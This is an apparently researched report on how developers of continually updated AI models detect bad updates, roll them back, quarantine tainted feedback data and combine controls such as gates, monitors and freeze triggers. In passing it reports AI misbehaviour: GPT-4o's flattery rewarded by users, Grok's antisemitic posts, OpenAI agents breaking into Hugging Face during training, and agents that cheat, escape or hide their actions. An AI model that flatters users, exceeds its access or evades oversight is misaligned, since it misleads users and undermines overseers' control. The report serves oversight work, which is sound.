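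Reasoning models are harder to test because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some endpoints return nothing unless the tester pays for up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On Amazon's Bedrock service, two of OpenAI's open-weight models hid their reasoning, so the border-input team couldn't observe the first token. In a survey of 131 endpoints, the team found border inputs on 76% with cheap requests and on 78% when it also paid for reasoning. Stability Monitor removes the reasoning and examines the first token of the answer, but Kaplan's results suggest that reasoning can prevent a change from showing in the answers.

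If a company replaces its model every five hours, a sensitive test should raise an alarm several times a day, and each alarm will be correct but of little use. For users of Composer in Cursor's Auto setting, a change in behaviour could also mean that Cursor has picked a different model. For such products, outsiders need regular tests of behaviour rather than tests that detect any change.

### From a cheap alarm to a full test

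For a model that is supposed to stay fixed, the cheap tests work best as a trigger for an expensive one. A developer who relies on someone else's API could proceed as follows:

1. Before launch, run a full behavioural suite on the chosen version. It should include the product's own tasks, refusals, sycophancy and a calibrated set of probes such as Kaplan's. Save the replies themselves as well as the scores.
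2. Record the baseline for a cheap test, and repeat that test every hour or every day.
3. When it raises an alarm, repeat it over a few more hours and from a second account, to rule out a brief fault or a single faulty server.
4. If the change persists, rerun the full suite and compare the new replies with the saved ones.
5. Depending on the result, accept the new version and save a new baseline, switch to another version or provider, or ask the provider for an explanation.

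Saving the replies matters because the customer may no longer have access to the old version. It also lets the same judge score the old and new replies on the same day, in case the judge has changed too.

If the full suite costs $200 to run, running it daily would cost $73,000 a year. Running it only after an alarm would cost about $170 a year, at the 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year that the log-probability study found. A cautious developer would also run it once a month, for another $2,400 a year, because a harmful change may be too small for the cheap test to flag, or may affect only users whom the tester's account doesn't resemble.

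Rerunning the test suite can still miss harm. The alarm indicates when to test the model but not which behavior to test, and if the suite lacks a relevant test, the new version will pass, as happened with Claude Code's length limit.

### What providers disclose

Providers could make much of this detection work unnecessary. In a study published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and seven that host other companies' models.

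| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publish safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Document a snapshot (a fixed version) that customers can pin | 5 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Let outsiders match an API reply to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

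Pinning means requesting a dated snapshot by its full name, so the provider doesn't automatically move the customer to a newer version. A customer who uses an alias has agreed to updates, knowingly or not. Anthropic says its aliases "update over time", and Google says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model. DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has used it for several versions.

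Pinning a dated model name is worthwhile, but it only commits the provider to serving that version. The model's behavior may still change if the provider changes the safety filters, routing or hardware. Some APIs also let customers set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed, which makes replies from one snapshot more repeatable but doesn't ensure that the same snapshot stays in service.

The companies averaged 44% on a scorecard covering version names, release notes, retirement policies, safety documents and support for outside monitoring. Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at about 62–63%, and Meta scored lowest, at 22%. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. The scorecard measures what companies document rather than how stable their models are, so a company with poor release notes might still change its models rarely.

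The hosting companies did similarly well on their own shorter list of questions, with six of the seven meeting three of the four criteria. They fell short mainly in disclosing quantisation and changes made by the original developer. This fits the field results, in which open-weight models on hosted services changed most often.

Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in ways that might deter independent evaluators. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. They argue that a provider should have to disclose a change or repeat its evaluations when the model gains significant capabilities, when its measured behaviour drifts, or when the provider replaces an important component. European rules already require providers to monitor their models and report updates, but often do not clearly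 define terms such as "material" or "substantial" change.

The behavioural condition is the most relevant to training on production data. A company that updates its model every five hours could hardly publish a full evaluation of each checkpoint, but it could publish the date of each release and regular measurements of how much the live model differs from its last fully tested checkpoint. Outsiders would still have to trust those figures, though their own tests could expose a company that falsely claimed to have changed nothing.

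Special hardware could reduce customers' need to trust the provider. Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. With 64 simultaneous requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered throughput by less than 3% and increased the time to the first token by about 16%. A provider could publish a fingerprint of its weights without revealing them, and customers could check that the fingerprint stays the same. Providers would have to adopt the system, customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the certificate would cover only the components the provider included.

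## How fast can a bad update be reversed, and what does reversal leave behind?

Once monitoring or user reports reveal a bad update, the developer can return traffic to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI took about three days to recognise that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong and about one more to withdraw it. The rollback restored the old model, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed, and OpenAI still had several days of ratings that users had given to flattering answers.

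### What a rollback needs

A developer can reverse a bad update only if it has kept an earlier version. The stored copy should include the system prompt, tool definitions, safety filters and serving software as well as the weights, because users' answers depend on all of them. The checkpoint also has to be a trusted one from before the fault appeared. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a fault that takes three days to recognise will have passed to about 14 later checkpoints. OpenAI had weeks between updates and may still not have gone back far enough when it restored the previous GPT-4o version. If that version was GG, it was probably one of the updates that Altman had just called too flattering.

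A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to return to an earlier version. *Model Rollback Velocity* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, describes a team that upgrades to a new model, regrets it and restores the old model name in its settings. If that name is an alias that the provider has since pointed at new weights, restoring it does not bring back the old model.

The old version also needs machines to run on. Keeping a second full set idle is expensive, so a developer usually has to convert its machines in batches. If each batch takes an hour to finish its current requests, load the old weights and pass a check, and the developer can spare 5% of its machines at a time, the switch takes 20 hours. OpenAI says its rollback took around 24 hours so that it could keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back first, according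 to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). A developer that has rolled out an update only 5% of the way can reverse it much faster, because most of its machines still run the old version.

When a rollback restores an older model, the prompts and tools have to match that model. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 4.7 also made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worse. A customer who switched back to an older model would still have had the limit in the prompt. Anthropic now tells its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they target.

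Somebody also needs the authority to order a rollback at any hour, since a fault can become clear outside working hours, as GPT-4o's did on a Sunday. This authority can be broad because it only allows a return to a version that has already passed testing. The authority to deploy a new version should be narrow.

A developer that sets a rollback trigger in advance chooses how bad is too bad before anyone has a stake in the result. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the new version made more factual errors on all six metrics than the version from three weeks earlier. Its score on MentalHealthBench fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI published these results and released the model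 anyway. That may have been a fair trade, since the new version still made fewer errors than August's GPT-5.6 Luna, but outsiders can't tell what result would have made OpenAI revert the update.

### How long the known reversals took

A dash in the table means that the company gave no figure.

| Case | What changed | Release to recognition | Decision to completion | Total time live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
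| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | 2–3 days | About 24 hours | About 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | – | – | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | – | – | 16 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Serving software | – | – | 56.5 hours |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, August–September 2025 | Serving bug | – | – | 10 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, August–September 2025 | Serving bug | – | – | 30 days |
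| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | System prompt | Up to 4 days | Immediate | 4 days |
| Claude Code idle-session bug, March–April 2026 | Software around the model | More than a week | – | 15 days |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March–April 2026 | Default setting | – | – | 34 days |

Only the GPT-4o case is a rollback of weights, and reports of any developer rolling back released weights in 2026 are hard to find. The accounts of the three Claude faults of 2025 come from Anthropic's notices, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* and *Anthropic status* (2025).

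In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

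In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a code update on the evening of 7 July, which had given the bot outdated instructions. After 16 hours xAI disabled the bot, then removed the old code. Switching a product off is the fastest reversal, but a developer will be reluctant to do it when customers depend on the product.

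How long a fault lasts seems to depend heavily on how obvious it is in a single reply. Grok's posts were public and obviously wrong. GPT-4o's flattery was private, and many users liked it. The Claude Code faults made a coding agent somewhat worse on some tasks. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026 but couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The three changes that caused the faults affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline.

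A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average, which may help explain why the Sonnet 4 bug, confined to "a small percentage" of requests, lasted for a month.

A developer also has to agree that a change is a fault before reversing it. Users complained about Claude Code's lower reasoning effort soon after the change, but Anthropic kept the new default for 34 days. Customers face a further delay because a provider's change doesn't appear in their own records. tianpan.co suggests that when a model alias starts pointing to a new version, a team using it will spend the first half-hour ruling out its own changes.

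### Why the prompt often changes first

A new system prompt can take effect with the next request and needs no extra machines. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on Sunday 27 April to mitigate much of the harm, and began rolling back the update on Monday.

A prompt instruction can also help when no clean version exists. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures, most often to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* explains that OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found one reward signal that favoured the words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even without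 the personality. Staff noticed while testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to the prompt to counter the habit.

Changing the system prompt leaves the learned tendency in the weights, so it may not be enough. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that, a few days after Grok's July posts, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. If he was right, removing the outdated instructions fixed only part of the problem.

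An emergency prompt is also an update. Grok's May incident and one of the Claude Code faults began with a prompt change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that the July posts followed a new instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The developer should therefore run its quick automated tests on the emergency wording. It should also remove that wording when the old weights return, because it was written to correct a different model.

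### Two tests of rollback rules

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds a small deployed model's mistakes, builds training data to correct them and retrains the model. One such model sorted requests into 30 types and got 453 of 2,999 wrong. A new version, trained on 1,254 examples, corrected 450 of those mistakes (99.3%) and broke one of 198 answers that had been right. The system then added 17 examples aimed at two of the remaining mistakes. Accuracy fell to 98.5%, or about four more mistakes, and the system went back to the previous version.

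The system rejects any version that breaks more than two previously correct answers, and it rolls back after any fall in score. A difference of four mistakes could be chance, but giving up two possible corrections was a small loss. The second version hadn't reached users, so rolling it back needed no spare machines and left no one with bad answers. This rollback shows that a strict rule can stop a developer from adding one repair on top of another, but not how quickly a live service could recover.

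Atreja and colleagues also restart every training run from the base model. The current dataset then determines the model's behaviour, so retraining on an earlier dataset restores the earlier behaviour. This is practical for small models that train in 2 to 30 minutes. Cursor's live loop continues from the weights in use, so a developer working that way has to save earlier checkpoints to be able to go back to them.

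Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested rollback on versions that had gone into use. They repeatedly retrained the skills of a simulated two-armed robot, in four runs of 13 updates. Three times in each run, they replaced the new version with a copy that they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights. They compared three policies:

- Accept every new version.
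- Accept every version, but restore the previous one if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three updates.
- Use a gate, which runs the old and new versions on 30 fresh trials each and accepts the new one only if its average reward is within 10% of the old one's.

| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward when one arrived | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
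|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | None |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |
| Gate | 12 of 12 | None | 22.5% |

Rollback caught all three damaged versions in three of the four runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all within the permitted 15%. With only four runs, the true share of runs that fail this way could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

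The gate's perfect score is unsurprising, because Qin and colleagues chose enough noise to push the damage well past the gate's 10% limit. Its results on undamaged versions are more informative. It rejected none of them in two runs but 40% and 50% in the other two, and nobody checked whether the rejected versions were better than the ones they would have replaced. Still, the gate acts before anyone depends on the new version, which no adjustment to the rollback rule can achieve.

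Rollback didn't speed up recovery either. Reward returned to normal after about one more update with or without it, except in one case without rollback, where it never recovered. More training evidently repaired most of the random damage. But more training wouldn't repair flattery that users reward, because each update would reinforce it.

For a chatbot, what is measured matters more than how large the limit is. The robot's reward measured how well it was doing its task, so damage lowered the reward, but flattery can raise users' approval of a chatbot.

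Comparing with recent versions also hides a slow decline. If each update lowered performance by 5%, the median of the last three versions would be the value from two updates earlier, so the measured drop would stay just under 10%. After ten updates, the model would have lost 40% of its performance without triggering the rule. The trigger therefore needs a fixed reference, as a drift monitor does.

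### What stays behind after the switch

Rollback can't undo what people did on the bad version's advice. Infobae recalls a Reddit user who said that the flattering version of GPT-4o had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Many of Grok's posts from May 2025 were deleted, but people had already read them. Companies can sometimes compensate users, as Anthropic did when it reset all subscribers' usage limits after the Claude Code faults. But code the agent wrote while faulty stays in customers' projects until somebody reviews it.

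Telling users about a bad update lets them reconsider what the model told them. OpenAI didn't announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to distrust the answers they received. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

Stored memories also survive a rollback. A flattering model might record that a user is a gifted investor, and the restored model would treat that note as fact. The restored model also reads the bad version's replies in open conversations and may continue in the same tone. A developer can label each memory with the version that wrote it, then ask the user whether to keep the doubtful ones.

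Some users will want the withdrawn version back. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one user described the old model's "warmth and understanding that felt... human" (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Within days OpenAI offered GPT-4o to paying subscribers again (Information Age, *OpenAI changing ChatGPT-5 after user backlash*, 2025). OpenAI was replacing a model, not rolling back an update, but users could react the same way when a flattering model is withdrawn. Ratings may fall after a correct rollback, and the developer shouldn't take that as evidence that the rollback was a mistake.

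A rollback can also leave the training system's own records out of date. In Qin and colleagues' program, a skill's record of its best past score could still refer to the version that the rollback had removed, so a later update would have to beat the wrong score. A developer that restores a checkpoint should also restore the matching baselines and training settings.

### Quarantining the data

Feedback on the bad version is the most dangerous thing a rollback leaves behind in a production loop. Users rewarded GPT-4o's flattery, so restoring the old weights and then training on those users' ratings could teach the model to flatter again. OpenAI later said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it hasn't explained what it did with the ratings of the flattering version.

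A developer can keep such data out of training as follows:

1. Label every record at the moment of collection with the checkpoint, system prompt, serving software and test group behind it. A model name isn't enough, because it can cover several versions.
2. When an alarm leads to a rollback, stop training and set aside every record since the bad version first reached any user, including those from the small A/B test.
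3. Set aside conversations that began with the bad version and continued with the restored one, and treat ratings from the first days after the switch with the same suspicion.
4. Trace everything built from those records, such as reward models, fine-tuning sets, monitoring baselines and later checkpoints. Restore copies from before the release, or rebuild them.
5. Keep the records for diagnosis, within the limits of what users have agreed to, and turn the clearest failures into gate tests.

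The labels matter because a developer often can't recognise bad records by their content. OpenAI could search its training data for mentions of goblins, but no similar keyword would find flattery. The fourth step matters because later training can spread a rewarded habit to other settings, as OpenAI warned in the goblin case.

Atreja and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logs of maths problems, 40% of which they had corrupted with false premises, reversed meanings and similar errors. Even with a correct answer supplied for every record, the model reached only 64.4% accuracy, compared with 71.2% after training on clean data alone. Filtering out the harmful records and keeping harmless noise such as typos raised accuracy to 72.2%. They knew which records were corrupt because they had corrupted them, but a developer would know this only if it had labelled its records beforehand.

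Some of the quarantined data can eventually be used again. Outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes a project's tests, are still valid whichever model wrote the code. A thumbs-up from the same conversation should stay out, since the user may have been rating the model's flattery. Simulated training can reuse the prompts, because the restored model writes new answers to them.

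How much data a rollback discards depends mostly on how long detection took. With a five-hour cycle, five days of data is 24 batches, and a fault that lasted 34 days would taint about 163. The developer also can't resume training on the last clean batch, because the restored checkpoint was already trained on it. That checkpoint has to serve users for a full collection period before there is fresh on-policy data for the next update.

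## How should the controls be combined?

A developer needs a rollback only when a bad update has got past every earlier control. How often that happens depends on whether the controls tend to miss the same updates. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of bad updates. If their misses are independent, a bad update gets past all three 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they tend to miss the same updates, this rate can be as high as 20%, which is no better than one check.

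### Checks that fail together

When a model is trained on production data, its controls are likely to share a blind spot, because the reward, the A/B metric and the live monitor can all depend on user approval. An update that makes the model more flattering then improves all three.

Most real cases probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose that 10% of bad updates are flattering ones that none of the three checks can detect, and that the checks' other misses are unrelated. Each check still misses 20% of bad updates, but together they miss 10.1%. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot lowers the combined miss rate only to 10.0%. Adding a cruder check instead, one that misses half of all bad updates but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 5.1%.

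A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 updates a year. If one in 50 is bad, about one bad update gets past all three checks every three or four years when their misses are unrelated. That rises to between three and four a year with the partial blind spot, and to seven a year when all three checks miss the same updates.

User approval is only one of the things that controls can have in common:

| What the controls share | Controls it can blind | What gets through | A check that doesn't share it |
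|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | Reward, A/B metric, live monitor | Flattery, and failures that users can't see | Questions with known answers, tool records |
| One AI judge | Reward, release gate, live monitor | Behaviour that the judge misreads | People reading a random sample |
| A reference that moves with the model | KL anchor, release gate, rollback trigger | Slow decline | A fixed trusted checkpoint |
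| Short chat prompts | Safety data, release gate, probes | Faults in long conversations and agent work | Replays of real sessions |

A developer can measure how often its checks miss the same faults by planting some. It trains, say, 50 deliberately damaged checkpoints, some flattering, some too willing to help with harmful requests, and some prone to false claims of success, then runs every check on each. If two checks each miss 10 of the 50 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about two of the same checkpoints. If both miss the same eight, the second check adds very little. This test covers only the faults that someone thought to plant.

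After Claude Code's idle-session bug passed review, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, with access to all the relevant code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, so running the older reviewer more often would probably not have helped.

A different kind of check can catch failures that a test suite misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and then restored limited access.

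### A five-hour loop, worked through

Suppose a developer's AI model handles ten million conversations a day. Two randomly chosen groups of consenting users each account for 5% of the traffic. One group receives a new checkpoint every five hours, while the other stays on the trusted checkpoint for comparison. Everyone else uses the latest version that passed a weekly review.

If collecting data takes three of the five hours, the fast group supplies about 62,500 conversations per cycle. At 20,000 tokens each, that is about 1.25 billion tokens, somewhat less than the billions that Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer. They also say that the training signal is noisy even with on-policy data and needs large batches, so a smaller product would need a longer cycle or a larger group.

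Training and deployment might leave 45 minutes for tests. With enough machines, thousands of short prompts can run at once and fit easily. Extra machines can't do much to shorten a conversation of 25 turns, and they can't make a person read faster or bring forward a harm that takes a week to appear. The schedule therefore depends on how long each check has to wait for its evidence:

| When | Checks | If they fail |
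|---|---|---|
| Each cycle, before training | Remove quarantined records and test accounts; look for kinds of action whose records have gone missing | Discard the batch |
| Each cycle, during training | KL anchor to the fixed trusted checkpoint; safety examples in every batch | Stop the run if the model moves beyond its permitted distance |
| Each cycle, before release | 2,000 harmful requests, 2,000 harmless lookalikes, 2,000 cases of pushback and a short coding suite, all compared with the trusted checkpoint | Keep the current version |
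| Each day | 7,700 prompts for each of six behaviours; probes with reasoning on and off; agents' claims compared with tool records | Freeze the loop after a second failure on fresh prompts |
| Each week | Long conversations with simulated users; expert testers; an audit of the combined reward; a week's results from the two user groups | Don't release to everyone |

The reward audit also has to run before the next cycle whenever someone changes the reward code.

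With 2,000 prompts, the gate in each cycle would detect a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% about three times in four, but it would almost never detect a rise of 0.02 percentage points. In a little over five days, 25 such rises would take the rate from 1% to 1.5%. The daily suite compares the live model with the same trusted checkpoint every time, so it has an 80% chance of detecting that increase in one run.

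Six daily tests at the 5% level would stop an unchanged model about once every four days. Requiring a failed test to fail again on fresh prompts cuts this to about once every two months. It also lowers the chance of catching the half-point rise on a given day from 80% to 64%, though the chance within two days is still 87%.

User satisfaction isn't one of the checks, because the reward already reflects it. The developer can still report it at the weekly review, but a high score shouldn't make up for a failed safety test. Abbas and colleagues propose the same rule for deployed systems in general. They set limits on severe harms that a system must meet before anyone compares its benefits, and they want those limits to hold for each affected group as well as on average.

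A freeze should stop training and releases together, since a suspect model that keeps serving users also keeps producing suspect data. The developer could fix these triggers in advance:

- A daily test fails twice.
- Confirmed severe harms in the fast group pass the limit of a sequential test against the comparison group.
- User approval rises for two days while scores from known-answer questions fall, which is what a flattering update would produce.
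- Three checkpoints in a row fail the gate.
- Nobody responds to an urgent alert within 30 minutes.

The first three should also return the fast group to the trusted checkpoint. The last resembles a rule that OpenAI adopted for its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops further output from a research job within 35 seconds. Recognising flattery in a production loop will take far longer than stopping it.

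Software can apply the triggers, and any engineer on call should be able to freeze the loop. Restarting the loop, or releasing a version to everyone, needs approval from people with the power to refuse. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for RL training give a veto to each of several senior managers, including a research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

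Vetoes can also share a blind spot if all the managers read the same summary. At least one manager should receive the testers' written objections directly. OpenAI's reviewers did not have such objections as a formal finding in April 2025. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the guidelines do include recorded dissents, and would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. The thresholds also need outside influence because, as Abbas and colleagues point out, the operator has an interest in loose limits. They recommend publishing the limits with reasons.

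If a bad update passes the gate and the daily suite catches it a day later, the updated model will have handled about 500,000 conversations, compared with ten million if everyone had received it. If only the weekly review catches it, the figures are 3.5 million and 70 million. The drawback is that most users wait up to about a week for each improvement.

This schedule depends on having one model with a lot of traffic. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. In a version that handles 1,000 conversations a day, a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear once every ten days on average.

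### Slow releases or fast ones

The best argument for slow releases is that some evidence takes time to collect. Expert testers need days with a model, and dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop. A slow schedule also gives outsiders a stable version to test, and leaves the people who approve releases with few enough decisions to consider each one properly.

The best argument for fast releases is that small changes are easier to trace and undo. A fault that appears between two daily checks must come from one of about five updates, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update bundled several changes. Fast releases also deliver repairs sooner. A rollback loses only a few hours of training, so developers have little reason to resist one.

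Speed can replace review if it limits the harm from bad updates equally well. Suppose a full review catches 80% of bad updates, and the developer takes two days to recognise and reverse each of the rest. A bad update then affects users for 0.4 days on average, or about ten hours. To do equally well without the review, a developer must recognise and reverse every bad update within ten hours, which is two cycles. If the unreviewed updates are small and do a fifth as much harm per day as large ones, the developer has two days.

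Ten hours is a plausible time for noticing broken tool calls, since programmers complain about them at once. It isn't plausible for flattery, which OpenAI took days to recognise in April 2025 even though the model's behaviour was extreme. Small updates limit harm only if they don't all push the model in the same direction, and a reward that favours flattery pushes it the same way every time.

Developers can also update different parts of the system at different rates. Abbas and colleagues suggest putting new facts and user preferences into a memory store, where the developer can correct or delete them without retraining. Only patterns that prove stable would go into the weights, in less frequent updates with regression tests. They argue by analogy with how people are thought to learn, and have no experiments to support the proposal. The memory store also needs rules on what the system may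 store and when it expires.

How often a model is updated should depend on how quickly the people affected would notice a fault. Autocomplete can update many times a day. A general assistant that people consult about their health or relationships needs the weekly review, even if a small group gets updates sooner. Anthropic moved towards this approach after the Claude Code faults. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, it promised gradual rollouts, a broader test suite and "soak periods", in which the change stays in limited use before wider release.

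### Plans fixed in advance

Regulators of medical software face the same conflict between full review and frequent updates. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. After the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. A plan has three parts, as The National Law Review explains:

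1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer must follow the plan as authorised, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission. The plans can cover both automatic and manual updates, according to StarFish Medical, a device design firm.

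A plan like this would suit the five-hour loop, but it requires a manufacturer to say what will change. That would be difficult for a developer whose model is trained on user approval, because the model learns whatever users reward. The developer could instead list the behaviours that must stay within fixed limits, along with the tests, freeze triggers and people responsible. This would be the schedule above, written down before training starts and approved by someone outside the team.

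Most manufacturers in a study of AI devices from 2023 to 2025 had no such plan, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. So there is little experience to show whether they work for systems that learn continuously. The plans also apply only to medical devices. A general chatbot isn't covered unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

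The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, and two of its articles address systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. For example, if a hiring tool ranks applicants and then trains on which ones recruiters choose, its earlier biases return as training data because recruiters mostly choose from the top of its list.

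Article 43 concerns the conformity assessment, which establishes that a system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes.

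Neither article's duties apply to high-risk systems yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Most assistants and coding agents fall outside these two articles because they aren't high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and California has a law on frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both. It covers released models but addresses only catastrophic and systemic risks, so a model that slowly becomes more flattering could pass every assessment of those risks.

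A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model can plan its own changes in advance, but not the model provider's. If the provider updates the model behind an alias, the product could fall outside what its documentation covers.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A case for a single checkpoint would be out of date within five hours, so a developer with a production loop would have to argue that the whole process is safe. The developer would need evidence that the checks catch planted faults, that the model can't drift far without triggering a freeze, and that a bad update can reach only a limited number of people.

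OpenAI has said the most about such documents for training. In August 2026, it announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered that evidence. On 29 September, it published guidelines that call for a structured safety case before a frontier RL run. The guidelines cover the model's alignment, the containment of its agents and live monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

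OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines cover only RL training and exclude internal and external deployment. A production loop combines training with external deployment, so it doesn't fit neatly inside or outside their scope. OpenAI also relies on training models in sandboxes without live internet access to contain them, because it can't yet be sure they are aligned. A model that learns from real users is already in their editors and conversations, so the developer has to rely on the other layers.

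One of the guidelines is that developers should make it easy to find everything that a misaligned model's outputs went into, such as training data or grading, so that they can remove its influence. This would help directly with user data, because a developer needs the same records to quarantine ratings of a flattering model. But the accounts of the guidelines focus on agents that cheat, escape or hide what they have done, and don't cover training on users' ratings. No laboratory appears to have published a safety case for training on production data.

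Outside assessment has a similar gap. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the firms' first assessments cover models during training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations of alignment after post-training. Of the four, Transluce's work seems the most likely to address sycophancy.

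A later proposal from OpenAI would probably not cover a production loop either. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication. OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Training on user approval could change how a model treats people but barely change its perplexity, so a long series of such updates might never trigger a review.
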